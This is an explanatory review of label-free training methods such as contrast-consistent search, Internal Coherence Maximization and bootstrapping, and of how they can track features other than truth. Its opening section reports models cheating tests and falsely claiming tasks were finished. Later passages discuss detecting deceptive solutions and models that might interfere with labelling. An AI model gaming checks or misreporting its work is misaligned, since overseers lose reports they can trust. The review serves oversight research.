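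Training also increases the share of errors that checkers rarely catch. Suppose a model's reports contain 60 errors of a kind that checkers catch 90% of the time and 40 of a kind that they catch 10% of the time. Checkers will miss 6 of the first kind and 36 of the second, so 86% of the missed errors are of the second kind. If training then rewards the reports that checkers approved, it mainly reinforces errors of that kind.

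The reviewers' experience with human mistakes may not help much. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a research agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake. Agents also produce more work than people can review carefully, and some of their arguments may eventually be too unfamiliar for people to follow.

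Current models already misreport their work on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own system cards, which report that on impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, partly because they can check whether a program works, but they have no equivalent check for a misleading interpretation of an experiment.

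Developers can measure how far their labels have fallen behind the model with tasks that are hard for ordinary raters but easy for specialists. For code review, they could have senior engineers examine a sample of subtle programs without a time limit, then look at the programs where senior and ordinary engineers disagree. If the model agrees with the ordinary engineers on those programs, it has either learned to predict their verdicts or missed the same bugs. Asking it for an input that makes each program fail would help separate these explanations, because a model that can supply one probably didn't miss the bug. For the hardest fuzzy questions, even specialists may not be reliable enough to set the standard. Developers then need other methods, such as training on easier labelled tasks or training without labels.

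## Training on coherent answers without any labels

When even specialists can't reliably label the hardest questions, a developer can look for answers that are consistent with each other. Labels that mark two contradictory statements as true must include an error. Coherence training searches for labels that avoid such conflicts and then trains the model on them. Majority-vote rewards also use only the model's own output, but they compare repeated answers to one question rather than answers to different questions.

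### Finding truth through consistency

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which fits a probe without truth labels. CCS turns each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" statement's activation, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last.

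The probe gives a probability p⁺ that the "Yes" statement is true and a probability p⁻ that the "No" statement is true. Training minimises the average of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises uncertainty, because a probe that always gave 0.5 would otherwise have zero loss. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25.

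Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions in the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed accurate on the same model (82.1% before, 83.8% after). This suggested that CCS could find correct answers in a model even when the model's own answers were false.

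A probe that reversed every answer would be just as consistent, so the loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two answers means "true". Burns and colleagues reported results for whichever interpretation was more accurate. Choosing it this way requires knowing some of the correct answers, though they also outlined a way to choose without them.

### Other things that are consistent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach the lowest possible CCS loss without tracking truth. It can instead track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as having an even number of letters. If the probe sets p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 for questions with the property and does the reverse for the rest, its loss is 0.

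The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to chance, and many of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

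In a subtler test, Alice classified texts by topic and always misclassified those about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes repeated her errors on new texts about companies. All the probes had the same training data and differed only in their random starting values.

Farquhar and colleagues expect stricter consistency rules to have the same problem. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each of these sets of beliefs can be consistent. Farquhar and colleagues also caution that their probes, which did not find the truth, may have detected something simpler than Alice's beliefs, such as whether two words in the prompt matched.

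### How Internal Coherence Maximization works

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a second requirement, which is that the labels should predict one another. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), uses a pretrained model's predictions instead of its activations. The task is to mark claims as true or false, and the method has six steps:

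1. Pick a few claims, typically eight, label them at random and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim, which may already have a label. Claims with a logical connection to labelled ones get priority.
3. Show the model all the other labelled claims and give the new claim the label that the model considers more probable.
4. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try every consistent pair of labels for the two claims and keep the pair with the highest score.
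5. Keep the change if it raises the score of the whole set. If it lowers the score, keep it only with a probability that shrinks with the size of the drop and as the search goes on. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape from a poor start.
6. After enough rounds, fine-tune the pretrained model on the labels.

The score of a set of labels is

U = α × Σ log P(label of claim i, given claim i and all the other labelled claims) − I

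The sum measures mutual predictability, or how confidently the model can infer each label from the rest. The term I counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order. Wen and colleagues started the weight α at 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search rejected too many labels.

Their small example has four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
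3. Hacking unit tests (cheating on checks of a program) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 must have opposite labels, and so must claims 3 and 4. The paper gives no numbers, so the probabilities in this table are invented to show how the formula works.

| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | Sum of logs | I | Score at α = 50 |
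|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

The labels in the top row fit the ordinary meaning of "harmless". The labels in the second row are consistent but reverse that meaning, which makes the concept less natural for the model. The labels in the third row mark lying as wrong but cheating on tests as acceptable, so they predict one another badly.

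The bottom row shows why the method repairs contradictions in a separate step. Its identical labels are easy to predict, and at α = 50 the penalty for contradictions is too small to offset that advantage, so this row has the highest score of the four. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions. The repair step rules out the bottom row, leaving the top row with the highest score.

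### Results against correct and human labels

The table compares the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models after training or prompting with labels from different sources. The last column is the accuracy of a CCS probe.

| Task | Correct labels | Crowdsourced labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school maths solutions (GSM8K) | 78.1% | – | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
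| Judging answers to TruthfulQA | 92.0% | – | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | – | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | – | 79.7% | 77.0% | – |

ICM's labels performed within about a point of correct labels on three tasks and better than crowdsourced human labels on the fourth. Wen and colleagues also made label sets just as accurate as ICM's but with random errors. Models prompted with these did worse, so ICM's labels must have had some advantage besides accuracy, perhaps because their errors fitted the model's understanding of the task.

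The blog task is the most relevant to cases where a model is better at a task than the people checking its answers. People got about 60% of the test pairs right, while the model using ICM's labels got about 80%. A developer who relied on those people for labels would have got much lower accuracy from the model.

The TruthfulQA result is less impressive than it looks because the method's consistency rule for this dataset used the correct labels. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) reported this problem. The rule required answers to the same question to share a label if they were both right or both wrong. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its country's government, and the dataset gives London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg the same label. A model that is sure about London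 can then label all four correctly. The leak probably explains only part of the result, since Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately without the consistency rule.

### Simpler methods and larger datasets

Shrivastava and colleagues also found that much simpler methods worked nearly as well. Showing the model a few randomly labelled examples closed 53–93% of the gap between giving it no examples and giving it many correctly labelled ones, apparently because the examples made the task clear whatever their labels. Their best simple method, bootstrapping, uses the model's answers from one round as examples in the next. When they also removed contradictions after each round, fine-tuning on the resulting labels closed 91–99% of the gap between the untrained model and one trained on correct labels.

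They had trouble reproducing ICM itself. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the method had labelled 256 examples. ICM also took hours on four powerful GPUs, because each new label requires rechecking all the others.

Correct labels had a clearer advantage with larger training sets. When the sets grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, accuracy with correct labels rose by about 10 points, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed. The researchers, who did not test ICM at this size, suggest that a model learns new things from large labelled datasets, while small ones mainly bring out what it already knows. Coherence training should therefore help a model use relevant knowledge it already has, but it can't supply missing facts.

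### An assistant trained on coherent labels

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. The pretrained model labelled which reply was more helpful, harmless and honest in each of 5,000 pairs. The replies were too long to fit in one prompt, so the researchers used a variant of ICM that repeatedly fine-tunes the model on part of the data and relabels the rest. They trained a reward model on the labels, then used it to train the assistant by reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with human labels of the quality that Anthropic uses for its products.

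The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code, where Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were particularly good. The scores came from another reward model, the one Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4, so they measure how highly that model rated the answers. The results don't include separate measures of hallucination or honesty, and they don't show whether the assistant would state its beliefs under pressure.

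### Finding a concept that the model doesn't have in mind

ICM can find only concepts that are prominent in the pretrained model. To show this, Wen and colleagues imagined a user who likes poems about the sun. They gave the model pairs of poems, only one of which contained the word "sun", and asked which was better. The question didn't reveal the user's taste, and ICM did no better than guessing. Its labels could fit the model's idea of a good poem perfectly without matching the user's.

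The method can also find concepts other than truth. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used it to predict how different kinds of people would answer opinion surveys. ICM's labels led to 71.7% accuracy on one set of survey questions and 81.9% on another, compared with 71.2% and 81.0% for correct labels. These results make ICM useful for representing a range of views, but they also confirm that opinions can be as coherent as facts. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to moral judgements and found that it did better than all the pretrained models and chatbots they compared it with.

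Whether ICM finds the truth therefore depends on which concept the prompt elicits from the model. When asked whether a claim is true, the model might label it according to whether it is true, whether most people believe it, or whether an answer key would mark it correct. An evaluation simulator's answers would also be coherent.

### Why coherent answers might be true

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why these methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

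Σ log₂ P(answer n, given answers 1 to n − 1)

This equals the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set. In the paper's example, a model gives a 30% probability to a person putting mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. The other four combinations pair mustard or another sauce on burgers with ketchup or another sauce on chips, and each has a probability of 17.5%. Mustard is therefore more likely than mayonnaise on burgers (35% against 30%), and so is ketchup on chips. But mayonnaise for both is the most coherent pair of answers, scoring log₂ 0.3, or −1.74, compared with −2.51 for mustard and ketchup. Without the minus sign, these scores are the number of bits needed to describe each pair, so coherence favours answers that follow a simple pattern.

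ICM scores answers differently, predicting each one from all the others rather than only the earlier ones. Suppose only 1% of people used mayonnaise for both foods, and nobody used it for just one. Each mayonnaise answer would predict the other perfectly, so their mutual predictability would be 0, the maximum, but their coherence would fall to −6.64. Mutual predictability measures how well the answers fit together, so it can be high even when the whole pattern is improbable.

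The theory treats the pretrained model as a prior, meaning an initial judgement of which sets of answers are plausible. Qiu and colleagues analyse a method that has N correct labels and chooses the answers that best match them, after subtracting a penalty of

√((2B + c) / 2N)

Here B is the number of bits needed to describe the answers under the prior, and c depends on how certain the guarantee has to be. They prove that, among penalties of this form, the one with the highest guaranteed accuracy uses the prior closest to the process that generates the right answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the best available prior because it has learned from the largest sample of text.

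This assumes that the model's probabilities are close to the distribution of right answers, which is doubtful for popular misconceptions. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) notes that models reproduce common human falsehoods, as one would expect if pre-training has no built-in preference for truth. The theorem also gives only a worst-case guarantee, and Qiu and colleagues say it doesn't prove that their penalty works better than others in practice. It applies to a method that has some correct labels, while ICM uses none. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that maximising coherence alone has the same effect under some conditions, because the pretrained model already reflects its training data.

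A conspiracy theory can be coherent too, but Qiu and colleagues argue that most coherent falsehoods conflict with the vast amount of information the model has learned, which lowers their coherence score. This seems right for a conspiracy theory that contradicts thousands of reliable documents, but the argument is weaker for a mistake that most of the documents share. A model trained only on 19th-century physics would probably give a higher coherence score to the claim that the aether exists than to the claim that it doesn't.

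Their experiments give some support to the theory. They asked GPT-5 for honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and for solutions that were wrong but convincing. A judge model with only 0.6 billion parameters gave higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions. But the honest solutions scored higher when the researchers measured how much solutions to related problems helped to predict one another. A weak checker may therefore detect some lies because they fit poorly with other answers. GPT-5 wrote these falsehoods on request, so it is unclear whether the measure would catch a model that had learned to deceive in training.

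In another experiment, a small Llama model's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds of coherence optimisation. The best round in each run averaged 45.9%, so the model often improved and then got worse, but knowing when to stop would have required correct answers to check against.

### Prominent features other than truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual tests are too easy. Their datasets have no feature more prominent than truth, contain about as many true claims as false ones, and include only questions with definite answers. The researchers built datasets without these advantages and tested bootstrapping, CCS and other probes on them. They used bootstrapping instead of ICM because it produced labels that were about as accurate with much less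 compute.

In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem. The prompt also attributed one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Changing one solution's punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. A professor's agreement is probably more salient to the model than exclamation marks, and real questions often include an expert's opinion. Canavan and colleagues also tried a remedy from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which adjusts activations separately within clusters, but it did not help appreciably.

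Another test used political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. When the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, the labels from nearly every method matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The only exceptions were methods that combined many probes. A developer who trained a model on the other methods' labels would teach it to treat one side's claims as true.

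### Unbalanced data and questions with no answer

Real data is often imbalanced. An AI agent that runs commands on a computer will mostly run safe ones, so a developer who wants to detect attacks may have few or no malicious examples. This imbalance is a problem for CCS. If every training claim is correct, all the "Yes" statements are true and all the "No" statements are false, so when CCS subtracts the average of each group, it removes the signal for truth along with the signal for the words "Yes" and "No".

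In the mathematics test, CCS did become much less accurate when all the training solutions were correct. But when they were all wrong, it did at least as well as with balanced data, which the same reasoning doesn't explain. On sequences of computer commands, no method that learned from the unlabelled data had an AUROC above 0.75 when at least 99% of the training sequences were safe.

Some questions have no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with normative political claims, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to wrong ones and middling scores to the political claims. To measure this, the researchers calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from the mathematics. A share near 100% would mean that the political claims all had similar, middling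 scores, and a method equally confident about both kinds of claim would be expected to get 50%.

Every method scored below 60%, including some that judged the mathematics well. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the researchers' summary of the study, reports that bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. A model trained on these labels could learn to present contested values as facts.

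### Adding labels from easier questions

Easy-to-hard training uses truth labels only on questions that people can answer reliably, in the hope that what the model learns will carry over to harder ones. Canavan and colleagues tested a simple version by training a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. The probe never trains on the harder data, so the balance of that data can't affect it. With Llama 3.1 70B, the probe separated safe from malicious commands with an AUROC of 0.87, by far the best result on unbalanced data. With the 8B model, its AUROC was only 0.67.

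The probe also tracked political leaning more than factual accuracy and was too confident about normative claims. Correct labels on easy questions can't rule out an evaluation simulator either.

The researchers also combined the two approaches. They trained one probe on the CCS loss for the hard questions and on correct labels for the easy ones. They hoped that consistency would identify prominent features in the hard data and that the easy labels would exclude those unrelated to truth. Other methods combined 128 or 256 probes, weighting them by their accuracy on the easy questions or by their agreement with one another. Some of these combinations avoided a misleading feature on one dataset but tracked a different one on another. For example, combined probes avoided political leaning in the PolitiFact test, but when the prompt asked whether comments were sexually explicit, their labels tracked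 toxicity at least about as closely as sexual explicitness.

The study used only prompts and probes and did not fine-tune any models, so it doesn't show how a model would behave after training on the faulty labels. Fine-tuning might make a method more robust, or it might build the errors into the model's answers. The mixture of mathematics and politics was artificial, and some methods failed partly because they learned to tell the two subjects apart. The researchers also did not test models that deliberately interfere with the labelling.

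### Failures that nobody can see

The researchers could identify these failures only because they had the correct answers. Developers would use coherence training when they lack such answers, and labels that track political leaning could then look as coherent as labels that track truth. The drop in the accuracy of ICM's labels on Alpaca from 75% to 46% would also have been hard to notice without the correct answers.

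Canavan and colleagues give the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Good results on school mathematics would be little evidence that a method could do this, and the method's failure might remain hidden until it caused serious harm. They recommend testing new methods on datasets that have the same difficulties as the intended use. A developer could include questions on which a popular belief or an expert in the prompt is known to be wrong. A method that fails these questions is unsafe to rely on, but one that passes could still follow another feature nobody thought to test.
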